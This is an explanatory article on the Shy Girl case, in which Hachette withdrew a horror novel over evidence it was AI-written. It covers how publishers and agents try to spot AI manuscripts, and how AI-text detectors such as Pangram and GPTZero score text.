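# Can publishers detect AI-written books? The evidence since Shy Girl

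## What was Shy Girl, and how did it reach a major publisher?

*Shy Girl* is a horror novel by the American writer Mia Ballard in which a man holds a young woman he met online captive and forces her to live as his pet. Ballard self-published it in February 2025. Hachette, one of the "Big Five" trade publishers, published a British edition that November and planned an American one for the following spring. On 19 March 2026, after months of accusations from readers that AI had written the book, Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. Ballard denies writing it with AI. According to The New York Times (2026), it appears to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher has pulled over evidence of AI use.

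The case gave the book trade a practical problem. If someone submits a manuscript that a machine wrote, can the publisher tell?

A language model is the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it produces text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. AI-generated text is text whose wording a model produced, while AI-assisted text is human writing that a model edited or helped to plan. An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a given passage. It produces a false positive when it labels human writing as AI, which may harm an innocent author. If it labels AI writing as human, that is a false negative, and the manuscript passes the check.

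### The usual route, and the one Shy Girl took

Most first novels reach a publisher through a literary agent. The journalist Ella Dorn (2026) describes the process in *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*. The author finishes a manuscript and sends several agents a query letter, a short pitch for the book. An agent who takes it on works through rounds of edits with the author, then puts it "on submission", which means offering it to editors at publishing houses. An editor who wants the book buys it for an imprint, a named publishing division of a larger company, and the author signs a contract.

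Agents read for literary and commercial promise, and nobody designed the system to detect AI writing. Still, an agent is one more experienced reader, with a reputation among editors to protect. One agent told Dorn he saw no point in representing a book if he could see that AI had written it.

No agent vetted *Shy Girl* before its British sale. Citing early coverage in the trade magazine *The Bookseller*, Dorn writes that a commissioning editor at Wildfire, a British imprint of Hachette, bought the novel directly from its author. Thad McIlroy (2026), a publishing consultant who played a large part in what followed, also reports in *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* that no agent brokered the deal. Ballard did not need an agent to argue that the book would sell, because it had already topped Amazon's horror chart.

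Deals of this kind are still a minority, but publishers now look for them. One agent told Dorn of colleagues who scan Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, for promising work. SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, an issue of publisher Sutherland House's newsletter, is more critical. It argues that the big publishers increasingly buy books based on Amazon rankings and TikTok attention, and so leave the judging to the market. If that is right, the lack of an agent was only part of the problem, because the publisher also relied on sales figures to decide what an editor would normally decide by reading the book.

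An editor at Orbit, another Hachette imprint, then acquired the North American rights from Wildfire, according to Hachette Book Group's *Acquisition Announcement*. Editors at two imprints had therefore accepted the book.

At least one of them had also worked on the prose. McIlroy borrowed the self-published version through an interlibrary loan and compared it with Hachette's British edition, which had copy edits, an extra section and an additional short story. In June 2025 Wildfire's commissioning editor had told *The Bookseller* that it was a pleasure to work with Ballard on "refining" the novel.

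### From the first suspicion to the withdrawal

Readers suspected early on that the book was written by AI. Dorn quotes a Reddit post from May 2025 in which a reader noted the book's odd formatting and wondered whether it was "entirely AI written". McIlroy dates the first accusations to five or six months before Orbit announced its edition on 30 July 2025, which would be within weeks of self-publication. Either way, the suspicion was public before Orbit's announcement. It is less certain that it was public before Wildfire committed to the book, since publishers often agree deals some time before announcing them. McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette had seen the talk, because online talk is the main reason publishers buy self-published books. That is a reasonable inference, but no one has produced a document to show it.

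The British edition came out in November 2025 despite the accusations. By March 2026 it had sold about 1,800 print copies, according to figures from the sales tracker NielsenIQ BookData that the *Times* reported and SHuSH quotes. The count leaves out e-books and the copies Ballard had sold on her own.

Pressure grew in January 2026, when a long Reddit post set out the case against the book and the YouTube channel Frankie's Shelf released a video titled "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop". The video examined the prose in detail over two hours and forty minutes. McIlroy dates it to 19 January and SHuSH to 29 January. It passed a million views before any newspaper covered the story.

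Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, heard of the claims and ran the full text through his software. It flagged 78% of the text as AI-generated, which is different from a 78% chance that AI wrote the book. Spero told the *Times* he was very confident that the novel was largely AI-generated or very heavily AI-assisted. According to The Drey Dossier, a newsletter whose writer sympathises with Ballard and has been in touch with her, Spero posted the result on X on 23 January and few people noticed.

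McIlroy got involved at the start of February, when an account executive at Pangram mentioned the online allegations. He had trouble buying the British edition from the United States, so he asked a friend in Austria for a copy, removed the bonus material and sent the rest to Pangram. Pangram returned a score of 78.4% overnight, and results from two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, supported it. McIlroy took the story to the *Times*, which assigned it to the reporter Alexandra Alter, and he answered Alter's questions over the next five weeks. The newspaper also ran passages through several detection tools it chose itself.

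The tests provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Pangram produced both the 78% and the 78.4% from much the same text, so the match between them is weaker evidence than the agreement of the other two services. The tip came from a firm that stood to gain customers if publishers became alarmed. The Drey Dossier adds that the file behind Spero's public scan came from a website known for pirated books, and that McIlroy later could not say for certain which edition he had tested. His article describes cutting material found only in the British edition, which suggests he tested that one. None of this makes the score wrong, but an accusation on this scale ought to rest on a copy whose origin everybody can check. McIlroy holds that such results should serve "only for guidance, not as proof of guilt".

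The *Times* says it approached Hachette on Wednesday 18 March. Hachette pulled the book on Thursday, and by that afternoon it had gone from Amazon and Hachette's website. Hachette said in a statement that Orbit would not publish the novel and that Wildfire had decided to stop publishing its edition, Paul Glynn reported for the BBC in *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*.

Hachette described its review of the text as thorough and lengthy, but SHuSH points out that it seems to have taken about a day. Erin Somers (2026) reports in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* that, according to the company, Orbit made the decision before the article appeared. That may well be true, but it does not establish whether the review began before the newspaper called. Hachette could plausibly say it did, since the video had been circulating since January. In April, the Authors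 Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* listed what remained unknown: the evidence the *Times* had brought, what the review consisted of, and whether Ballard had a chance to respond to it.

Accounts also disagree about the planned American release date. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) gives 19 May, and The Washington Times (2026) also gives May. But Orbit had announced the book for April, and Hachette Book Group's catalogue entry for *Shy Girl* listed the paperback for 21 April. April is better supported, unless Hachette moved the date shortly before cancelling. Either way, Hachette withdrew the book only weeks before it was due in American shops.

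### Ballard's account

In an email to the *Times* late on 19 March, Ballard denied using AI to write *Shy Girl* but said that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. Her denial is narrower than many summaries suggest. She told the newspaper that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do". She also said she could not explain how the editing had been done because she was pursuing legal action.

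Ballard does not dispute that AI contributed to the text, but she denies using it herself and, according to Publishers Weekly, says she did not know about it at the time.

Ballard had said something similar before Hachette acted. *A Major Book Release Was Scrapped Due to AI Accusations*, a history of the affair on the blog Lit Laugh Luv, describes a since-deleted comment under the Frankie's Shelf video in which she said she had not used AI to write the novel but could not guarantee that an editor had not. *Typing or prompting?*, an article in the Irish student newspaper University Observer, presents this as a change of story, from a flat denial of any AI use to a suggestion that a friend might have used ChatGPT to review the draft. The two positions are compatible if Ballard learned of the editing, or began to suspect it, only after the accusations started.

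A detector cannot show whether the author or an editor used AI, because the wording would be the same either way. But Pangram flagged more than three-quarters of the novel. If that is roughly right, the acquaintance did far more than correct punctuation, and most of the book would count as AI-generated rather than AI-assisted. Drafts from before the edit would help show whether that happened. Ballard has not described the editing in public.

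### Why a publisher needs to know who wrote the words

The first reason is the contract. Standard publishing agreements contain representations and warranties, in which the author makes a legally binding promise that the text is original. The Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, interprets "original" as copyright law does, to mean created by a human author. On that reading, an author who submits more than a minimal amount of AI-generated text without disclosing it has broken the promise, and the publisher may be entitled to end the agreement. The Guild thinks a wholly AI-generated plot, or characters taken wholesale from a model, could also break it. Authors may generally use AI for research and outlining, provided they do not copy the output into the book.

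Many contracts never mention AI. The *Times* found that publishers often rely on the word "original" and leave authors to guess whether it allows, for example, asking a chatbot for a plot twist or having it polish a draft. Most large publishers have avoided an outright ban, partly because they know authors use AI for tasks other than writing the text, and partly because they want their own staff to use it for things like marketing copy. Hachette does ask authors to disclose whether they are using AI.

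An author who gives this kind of warranty vouches for the whole text, including any changes made by a hired editor. If Ballard's account is right and the acquaintance did rewrite the novel with a model, Ballard could have been honest with Hachette and still have given an untrue warranty.

Copyright is the second reason. A publisher essentially buys the exclusive right to sell copies of a book, and that right depends on copyright, which in the United States requires a human author. The Guild said in April 2026 that federal courts and the US Copyright Office had consistently refused to protect machine-generated material. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture and named his own AI system as its sole author. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to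 hear the case a year later, which left the ruling in place.

A novel is seldom as clear-cut as Thaler's picture. The Copyright Office will register the parts of a mixed work that a person wrote, but not the parts a model generated. A publisher with such a book would own rights in some pages and perhaps not in others, and might have no reliable way to tell a court which were which. Anyone could copy the unprotected passages. It also makes no difference whether Ballard or the editor used the model, because copyright depends on how the words were produced.

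The Authors Guild believes that readers want a human connection with the author and feel cheated when they discover there was none. The novelist Andrea Bartz (2026), in *The 'Shy Girl' Fiasco Shows Why Trust in Writers Is Plummeting*, thinks it is clear that most readers at least want to be told about AI use. Both speak for working writers, who have an interest in readers feeling this way, but the reaction to *Shy Girl* gives them some support. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect a market position rather than a purely ethical one, and that Hachette became concerned once reviewers and readers pushed back. The dates fit her account, since the company had the text for months and acted after the objections had become loud.

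McIlroy instead concludes that Hachette could have published the American edition with a clear notice about the use of AI and let readers judge for themselves. Some readers had enjoyed *Shy Girl*, and a notice would have addressed the complaint about deception, though not the lack of copyright. He expects that authors will eventually stop certifying that their words are original and instead certify that they take responsibility for them.

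For now, publishers rely on the author's word. A warranty gives the publisher a remedy if that word turns out to be false, but it doesn't help an editor decide whether to believe the author when considering a manuscript.

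## What did publishers and agents admit about detecting AI?

On 29 March 2026, ten days after Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, The Guardian published a report by Amelia Hill on how the book trade was coping with AI writing. Hill quoted the literary agent Kate Nash, an unnamed editor at a Big Five publisher, the head of a British writers' organisation and three academics. Nash and the editor described what happens in their own offices, which they are well placed to know. Only experiments can settle the academics' claims about what detection software can do in general.

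### A prompt at the top of a query letter

Nash had noticed that query letters were becoming more thorough but also formulaic. Then one arrived with the AI prompt still at the top, apparently because the author had copied a chatbot's answer along with the instruction that produced it. After that, Nash could no longer take a thorough letter as a sign of a diligent author, because a chatbot might just as well have written it.

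The letter is good evidence that authors use AI to write pitches, but very weak evidence about whether anyone can detect AI in a book. Nash knew a machine had written it only because the author accidentally left in a line that gave it away, which anyone who reread the letter before sending it would have deleted. A query letter is also a poor guide to the manuscript. It is short sales copy that follows a convention, so letters people write themselves sound formulaic too, and a novelist who uses a chatbot for the letter may still have written every word of the novel.

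Other agents had seen the same trend before *Shy Girl* became a scandal. According to The Bookseller's *February 2026 News for Emerging Authors* (2026), several agencies were adding lines to their submission guidelines urging authors not to use AI, because agents were finding more of it in letters and manuscripts. Two agents told Dorn that AI-written submissions had increased. One of them, who deals mostly with non-fiction, complained of a rising "level of repetition and inauthenticity" in his inbox. These are impressions rather than counts, and they leave out any AI writing the agents didn't recognize.

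### "Very little we can do"

Hill's anonymous editor said that authors sign contracts committing them to original work and that the publisher runs manuscripts through several detection tools. But the editor conceded that the tools are fallible, and that if an author is determined to use AI and hides it, "there's very little we can do".

One reason to believe the editor is that admitting its checks can fail makes a publisher look bad. But ten days after *Shy Girl*, the admission was also convenient, because if nobody can catch an author determined to hide their use of AI, nobody at a publishing house is to blame for missing one.

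The excuse doesn't fit *Shy Girl* very well, since no evidence has emerged that anybody disguised its text. Readers grew suspicious from reading it, and a publisher that routinely ran its acquisitions through Pangram would have seen something like the 78% score before printing. Perhaps Hachette ran no such check, used a tool that missed the problem, or saw a high score and went ahead. The company made no definitive statement on the claims themselves, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (April 2026).

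The editor's account of contracts matches what other people in the trade have said under their own names. Hannah Bowman, who chairs the AI committee of the Association of American Literary Agents, said in Poets & Writers' *The Writer in the Machine* in the summer of 2025 that some publishers now require authors to promise explicitly that they did not use AI. That is clearer than the word "original", but it still relies on the author's honesty. Alana Wilcox, the editorial director of Coach House Books in Toronto, wrote in The Canadian Press' *How Canadian publishers are pushing back against AI* (2026) that her firm's contract asks authors to affirm that their book contains no AI-generated material, "but there is no reliable way to police this".

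Wilcox also considers the existing detectors unreliable. She doesn't want to support them either, because they are AI systems themselves and she believes developers trained such systems on stolen books. Coach House would therefore have a reason to avoid detectors even if they worked, so her opinion of their accuracy is weaker evidence than her account of the contract.

Writers' organisations are in much the same position. Hill's report included Anna Ganley, chief executive of the Society of Authors, which represents writers in Britain. The society offers members a "human authored" logo to attest that they did not use AI to generate or substantially shape their prose. The logo lets honest authors say this publicly, but an editor who doubts an author's word has no more reason to believe the logo.

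### Were publishers really running the tools?

The editor's claim about detection tools contradicted the view of Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business in her newsletter *The Bottom Line*. Soon after the withdrawal, she wrote that she did not think any Big Five or other commercial publisher made "widespread, institutional use" of detection software at any stage. She knew of publishers, though, that used it to open a conversation with an author already under contract. Some editors find it easier to mention a third party's score than to make what feels like a personal accusation. She also quoted an agent who said that academic publishers had been alert to AI from the beginning, while trade publishers had been "rather laissez-faire" and trusted authors to be honest.

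A New York Times article from April 2026, which also ran in The Irish Times as *After the Shy Girl controversy, where does publishing’s AI problem leave authors*, supports Friedman. It found that most big publishers had no clear rules on how authors may use AI and expected authors to be open about using it. A publisher that screened every manuscript would need a rule for handling high scores.

Friedman and the anonymous editor could both have been right. An editor can upload a manuscript to a detector without any company policy, and the rest of the company may never hear of it. In September, Friedman (2026) noted in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts* that large corporations don't always know what their thousands of employees are doing. By then Penguin Random House had said publicly that it used detection software, and she guessed that many other publishers used it without saying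 so. The most plausible reading is that Hill's editor described what one team or publisher did, and that this was not yet standard across the industry in March 2026.

If editors only run detection software on manuscripts they already suspect, it can confirm or weaken their suspicion, but it won't catch a book that nobody suspects. No one has shown that any editor at Hachette raised concerns about *Shy Girl*.

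Agents have even less use for detectors. In *Are Agents Running Your Work Through Pangram?*, a post from 1 December, Kate McKean (2026) said that agents won't run a submission through such software in "99.9%" of cases. The figure is rhetorical, and she acknowledged that at least one agent had done it. She explained that agents can turn down a manuscript for any reason, so they don't need to prove anything. If a submission felt like AI to her, she would probably also find it dull or too familiar and reject it for that. If she thought a book was great but was suspicious of it, she would probably still pass and let another agent take the risk.

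That is a sensible way to run a small business, but it means nobody will learn how often agents are wrong. A publisher that cancels a contract has to give a reason, which the author can dispute, but a writer whose own prose strikes an agent as artificial just gets another rejection. McKean thinks a good book will find a different agent, which is less reassuring if many agents come to share the same suspicions.

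### Why so few people would talk

Hill's editor would speak only anonymously, which was still more than most reporters got. In the weeks after the withdrawal, Dorn contacted more than 30 book editors to ask how they dealt with AI-generated submissions. She searched company websites and LinkedIn, and guessed at hidden email addresses until a message got through. None would tell her anything, and Orbit did not respond.

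Publishers Weekly asked the Big Five for comment, and only Penguin Random House replied. The company said its contracts require "original" work and that it had trained editorial staff to agree limits on AI use with authors and illustrators. It did not say what an editor should do if they suspect an author is lying.

Agents were more willing to speak. Jennifer Weltz, the president of the Jean V. Naggar Literary Agency, told the magazine that the *Shy Girl* case went wrong because of a lack of communication and transparency, and Bowman said much the same. More communication and transparency would help authors who would follow the rules if somebody explained them, but not the kind of author Hill's editor was worried about, who knows the rules and hides the evidence. Rachel Noorda said accusations of AI use are "incredibly difficult to prove" and will inevitably fall on some authors who never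 used it.

Publishers may have stayed silent because they had no checks to describe, but there are other possible explanations. Ballard was pursuing legal action, and lawyers tend to discourage comment in such cases. Publishers also had their own use of AI to defend. The one insider who finally agreed to talk to Dorn, a worker in corporate publishing, said that operational staff were using it and that there was talk of having it write back-cover blurbs. Hachette tells authors on its website that it uses AI for "operational" tasks and not "creative" ones, but admits that the line can be difficult to draw, so an editor who condemned AI in public would have had to explain where that line was.

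Publishers and agents who spoke openly about AI risked a backlash. The publishing blogger Nathan Bransford (2026) recounts in *A.I. litmus tests are counterproductive* that in July 2026 a literary agent complained online about AI slop in query letters and also said that AI can help find comparable titles. The second comment drew outrage from writers. Publishers may also keep quiet because naming their detector would tell authors which one they need to beat.

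Dorn's insider blamed layoffs for letting a book like *Shy Girl* through. She said the cuts had fallen largely on managing editors, who oversee a book's progress to print, and copy editors, who go through the text in detail. The remaining editors handle more books with less time and sometimes skip steps. In her view, the Big Five of ten or fifteen years ago might have had the staff to catch the novel. She is one anonymous source, and the copy edits in Hachette's British edition show that somebody did work on the text. But if she is right, part of the problem that publishers attribute to technology comes from understaffing, which they could fix by spending money.

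### What the trade already suspected in 2025

The novelist Lincoln Michel, quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*, wrote that everyone in publishing knew a scandal like this was coming and that every editor he knew had been "crossing their fingers" that it would happen to somebody else.

Jane Friedman's interviews with agents and publishers about AI in submissions are better evidence than Michel's recollection. She published them on 30 July 2025, the day Orbit announced its edition of *Shy Girl*. Some agents had begun asking about AI on their submission forms. Vicky Weber of the Creative Media Agency used a form that blocked any writer who ticked yes, and it had stopped about 25 queries. Weber asked because of the copyright problem, and did not object to writers using AI only to generate ideas. Blocked writers could return and change their answer. Anyone willing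 to lie can get past such a form, which stops only writers who answer honestly or misread the question.

Publishers were finding AI in their submissions too. Joe Biel, the founder of Microcosm Publishing, said AI-generated material arrived daily and that it "says nothing at length". He also said that established authors had used AI and denied it, and that his editors could tell because the tone and quality differed so much from the revisions they usually received. Editors can't make that comparison with a first novel, because they have no experience of the author. At the University of Chicago Press, the editor Mary Laur had started to receive proposals with statements about AI use. One author credited the chatbot Claude with helping to organise the manuscript, which Laur did not treat as grounds for rejection. A colleague of hers felt certain that other authors had used AI in their proposals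 without saying so.

Several of the people Friedman interviewed thought AI prose was painfully obvious. One agent compared it to a clever 22-year-old intern with a "little sass mouth", and another mentioned too many adjectives and a habit of listing things in threes. Jennifer Herrera, an agent at the David Black Literary Agency, worried that AI would improve until its use was not obvious at all. Her agency had discussed paying for a closed system that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated, and she believed publishers either had such systems or soon would. She said the trade was reluctant to set rules because an agent or publisher who took a clear stance might later have to retreat from it. Agents and publishers have not settled on a common position since. The literary scout Kelly Farber has called for agents to act collectively in *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*.

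### What the academics claimed

Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, gave Hill the harshest assessment of detectors. He said that AI detection technology "simply doesn't work" and compared the situation to antibiotic resistance. Juola works on authorship attribution, which means identifying writers from their style, and is best known for the analysis that helped unmask J. K. Rowling as the crime novelist Robert Galbraith.

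The comparison to antibiotics supports a milder claim than the verdict. An antibiotic first kills the vulnerable bacteria, then gradually becomes less effective as the survivors multiply. If detectors work the same way, they catch a good deal of AI writing when they are new and less once authors and software companies adapt. Nobody would need to adapt to a detector that never worked. Detector companies can also retrain their software on the output of new models, much as drug companies can develop new antibiotics, so the analogy doesn't show whether detection or evasion is ahead at any given moment.

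Mor Naaman, who studies AI and communication at Cornell Tech, expected the problem to get worse. Josh Bernoff, a ghostwriter whom Friedman interviewed in 2025, had already predicted that detection would probably become meaningless because models would improve and users would customise them. He said a chatbot given the four million words of his blog would sound like him rather than like a chatbot. Friedman (2026), who by November had come to regard Pangram as useful to publishers, still wondered in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* whether detection could keep up with authors who use AI in sophisticated ways.

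Nikhil Garg, also of Cornell Tech, described how an author might hide the use of AI by running the text through a detector, editing it, and testing it again until it passes. This takes no technical skill, only access to the detector the publisher will use or one that behaves like it. An editor can make this harder by running several detectors, since the text has to pass all of them, but the author can subscribe to several as well.

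Deleting a few sentences can reverse a result that a detector presents as certain, as Antonio Bricio found. Bricio, an engineering consultant in Mexico with an unpublished science-fiction thriller, told the *Times* that he doesn't use AI to write, apart from translating an occasional word or phrase from Spanish. He uploaded a chapter to the detector Originality, which reported 100% confidence that he had used AI in some way. He found the phrases that had triggered the result, deleted some sentences and ran the chapter again. This time the software reported 100% confidence that a human had written it. Another checker, Ace, labelled Andrea Bartz's own prose 82% AI-generated and then offered to "humanise" it. Two single passages can't establish an error rate, and neither test used Pangram.

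The academics' objections need separate tests, because any one could be true without the others. Detectors may make mistakes on ordinary text, either by flagging human writing as AI or by missing AI prose that nobody has disguised. Rewriting AI prose may keep a detector from recognizing it, even if the detector does well on undisguised text. And detection may become harder as models improve, however well it works today. The Big Five editor's admission depends mainly on the claim about rewriting. Juola's verdict holds only if detectors also fail on ordinary manuscripts.

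## How does a detector decide that AI wrote a passage?

An AI-text detector analyzes only the passage itself, not the writer's chatbot history or earlier drafts. Unless it can read a watermark, which is a hidden signal that an AI company can build into its model's output, it has to infer the passage's origin from its style. The older of the two main methods measures how predictable the words are to a language model. Pangram and GPTZero now train a classifier instead, which is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories.

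### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one, usually one of the more likely ones. A detector can apply the same calculation to a finished text to find the probability that a model would have given each word. If nearly every word was a likely choice, the text resembles a model's output.

Perplexity reduces all these probabilities to one number:

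perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave word i given the words before it. For example, four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely words each time. If the last word's probability were 0.001 instead, perplexity would rise to about 11. People tend to choose unlikely words more often than models do, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI.

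GLTR, a research tool from 2019, used a simple version of this idea. It counted how many words in a text were among the model's top 10, 100 or 1,000 predictions. The first version of GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", which *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes as the standard deviation of perplexity from sentence to sentence. Perplexity tends to vary less in chatbot text than in human writing, where a strange sentence may follow three plain ones.

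Text about some subjects is harder to predict than text about others, whether a person or AI wrote it. DetectGPT, from 2023, deals with this by comparing a passage with altered copies of itself. A smaller model replaces some of the words to make, say, a hundred slightly different versions, and the detector calculates how probable each one is. If the original is clearly more probable than its copies, DetectGPT treats that as a sign of AI. Most changes to AI text make it less probable because the model had already picked highly probable words, while changes to a person's writing can make it more or less probable.

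Another difficulty is that the detector doesn't have the prompt. If someone asks a chatbot for a romance between two lighthouse inspectors, the story will contain words that look improbable to anyone who hasn't read the request. According to *GPTZero* (2026), the technical report on that company's detector by Adam, Cui and colleagues, the Binoculars method tries to allow for this by using two language models. The method, introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), compares the text's perplexity with a "cross-perplexity", which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. When the subject makes the next word hard for any model to predict, both figures rise, so the comparison between them changes less than perplexity alone would.

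### Why the US Constitution looks like AI

Perplexity fails badly on famous old texts. A document like the US Constitution appears many times in the writing that language models learn from. After "We the People of the United States, in Order to form a more perfect", a model will give nearly all the probability to "Union". The same happens in line after line, so the document's perplexity is extremely low and the detector flags it. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), written by Pangram's founders, gives the Declaration of Independence as an example. Perplexity can be low because the model learned from the text or because it wrote the text, and the score can't distinguish the two.

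This matters little for a new novel, which is unlikely to be in any model's training data. It is also a poor argument against Pangram, which doesn't measure perplexity.

A better reason for publishers to avoid these methods is that the companies behind the leading chatbots keep their models private, so a detector has to estimate the probabilities with another model, often an older one. When Adam and colleagues ran Binoculars on creative writing from four recent chatbots, it caught only 22% of the AI texts. GPTZero competes with such tools, but *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), which proposes a new method of the same family, found that the simplest version, plain likelihood, does even worse on short passages. With the threshold set to flag 5% of human texts, it caught just under 5% of the AI ones, about the same as flagging texts at random.

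### Training on matched pairs

Developers train a classifier by giving a neural network many passages that they know were written by humans or by AI, and adjusting the network when it labels one incorrectly. The network learns whatever patterns separate the two groups, so the developers don't need a theory of how AI writing differs from human writing. Some of these patterns are easy to name. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times more often in AI-edited text than in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times more often. A network can also combine many weaker patterns that nobody has named, which makes its answers hard to explain to an accused author.

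The network can learn the wrong difference between human and AI text. If all the human examples are restaurant reviews and all the AI examples are essays, the network will learn to tell reviews from essays. Adam and colleagues found a dataset of scientific papers whose human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal capitals. A network trained on this dataset could score well without learning anything about prose.

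Pangram makes an AI counterpart for each human text, which Emi and Spero call a "synthetic mirror". For a student essay, they ask a chatbot to suggest a title, then to write a new essay with that title and about the same length. Sometimes they give the chatbot the opening sentences and have it continue, which pushes it towards the original author's style. They also remove phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", so that the network doesn't rely on the kind of slip that gave away Kate Nash's query letter. Since the two texts match in topic and length, the network has to find differences in how they are written.

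Emi and Spero had about 28 million human documents, including seven million from books. All dated from 2021 or earlier, to exclude AI writing. But accuracy stopped improving after about 40,000 examples of each type of text, because most examples were too easy for the network to learn more from. They therefore ran the partly trained detector on the human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They added these and an AI mirror of each to the training set, then trained the detector again, repeating the process for as long as it helped. This technique, called hard negative mining, cut false positives on book passages from 0.85% to 0.01%, by the company's own measurements.

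Hard negative mining reduces false accusations, but it doesn't train the network to recognise a new chatbot's writing. Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released an update to correct this. A manuscript written with a new model may therefore pass a check one month and fail it the next.

### Grading the amount of AI editing

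Emi and Spero's 2024 detector sorted text into human and AI, which is too crude for text that an author wrote and a chatbot revised. Asking a chatbot to revise text is common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change existing text rather than produce something new.

If a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, each word has a clear author. But if the chatbot paraphrases the person's paragraph, every sentence combines the person's ideas with the chatbot's wording, so individual words no longer have a clear author. EditLens, which Pangram's researchers developed with academic colleagues, therefore estimates how much AI has changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

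To train it, they took human texts and had chatbots edit them, using a collection of 303 instructions. For each original x and edited version y, they calculated the size of the change:

Δ(x, y) = 1 − similarity(x, y)

One way to measure the similarity between an original text and its edited version is to convert each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compare the lists. Another is to count how many phrases in the edited version have a close counterpart in the original. Both measures agreed moderately well with three experienced readers who judged which of two edited versions AI had changed more.

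The network then learned to predict Δ from the edited text alone. This step is necessary because a publisher doesn't have an unedited original to compare against. The score therefore estimates how far a text has moved from a draft that the software has never processed and that may not exist.

The scores are mostly what you'd expect. Thai and colleagues applied nine standard commands from the writing assistant Grammarly to human texts. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. When training the detector, they counted very small changes as no change, so a human label doesn't rule out a few AI corrections.

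Two chapters can still get the same score when they differ in a way an editor would care about. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the overall amount of AI editing as the share of the text that AI edited multiplied by how heavily it edited that share. Light changes to 80% of a chapter (0.8 × 0.25) and heavy rewriting of a quarter of it (0.25 × 0.8) both come to 0.2.

Pangram (2025) added EditLens to its commercial product in version 3.0, released in December 2025. That version labels text as human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which a score of up to 0.25 counts as human, a score of 0.75 or more counts as AI, and 0.5 separates light from moderate assistance.

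### How GPTZero differs

GPTZero has also moved to a trained classifier. The version Adam and colleagues describe classifies documents as human, AI or mixed, and scores each sentence separately. The mixed category deals with an ambiguity in older detectors, where "50% AI" could mean either that AI wrote half the text or that there was a 50% chance it wrote all of it.

GPTZero and Pangram classify AI-edited writing differently. GPTZero treats human writing that a chatbot has tidied up as a subcategory of AI, called "polished". A novelist who asks a chatbot to smooth out a chapter could therefore get "lightly AI-assisted" from Pangram and a type of AI from GPTZero, with each result correct by that program's definitions.

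GPTZero also corrects mistakes in its detector, partly by letting users dispute results and looking for groups of similar complaints. To protect writers, it changes some low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" results to "human" before showing them. Its list of training material includes 16 million news items but has no separate category for books or fiction. Adam and colleagues found that the detector performed well on creative writing, but this was the company's own test and not a trial on novels.

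Pangram's and GPTZero's detectors often agree, but not always. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared earlier versions of both on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but on only 392 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI.

An editor may not need a specialised detector. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and could quote the passages that led to its answer. Those quotations give an editor something to check, unlike a bare score.

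### From windows to a book score

A novel is too long for most detectors to process in one piece, so they divide it into windows. Pangram gives each window its own label, a score from 0 to 1 and a level of confidence. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports a resolution of about 75 words for version 3.1 of the detector. That version came out on 16 January 2026, a week before Spero posted his result for *Shy Girl*, so he probably used it.

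The windows vary in length. According to *Introducing the New Result Page* (Pan, 2025), Pangram used to cut text into fixed chunks that sometimes overlapped, and customers asked why the same passage appeared as both AI and human. Since October 2025 it has adjusted the boundaries to fit the text. It also considers the rest of the document when labelling a window. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports a few informal trials in which identical sentences received different labels when the surrounding text changed. An editor who pastes in one suspicious page may therefore get a different answer from one who uploads the whole chapter.

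The clearest published method for turning these labels into a score for a whole book comes from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, a study of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon. They removed material such as copyright pages and author biographies, ran each chapter through Pangram 3.3 and added up the windows:

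P = 100 × (windows not labelled human) / (all windows)

If Pangram labels 195 of a novel's 250 windows as something other than human, P is 100 × 195 / 250, or 78%. Chakrabarty and colleagues say a book has "substantial AI text" if it scores above 25%, and "light AI text" if it scores above zero but no higher than 25%.

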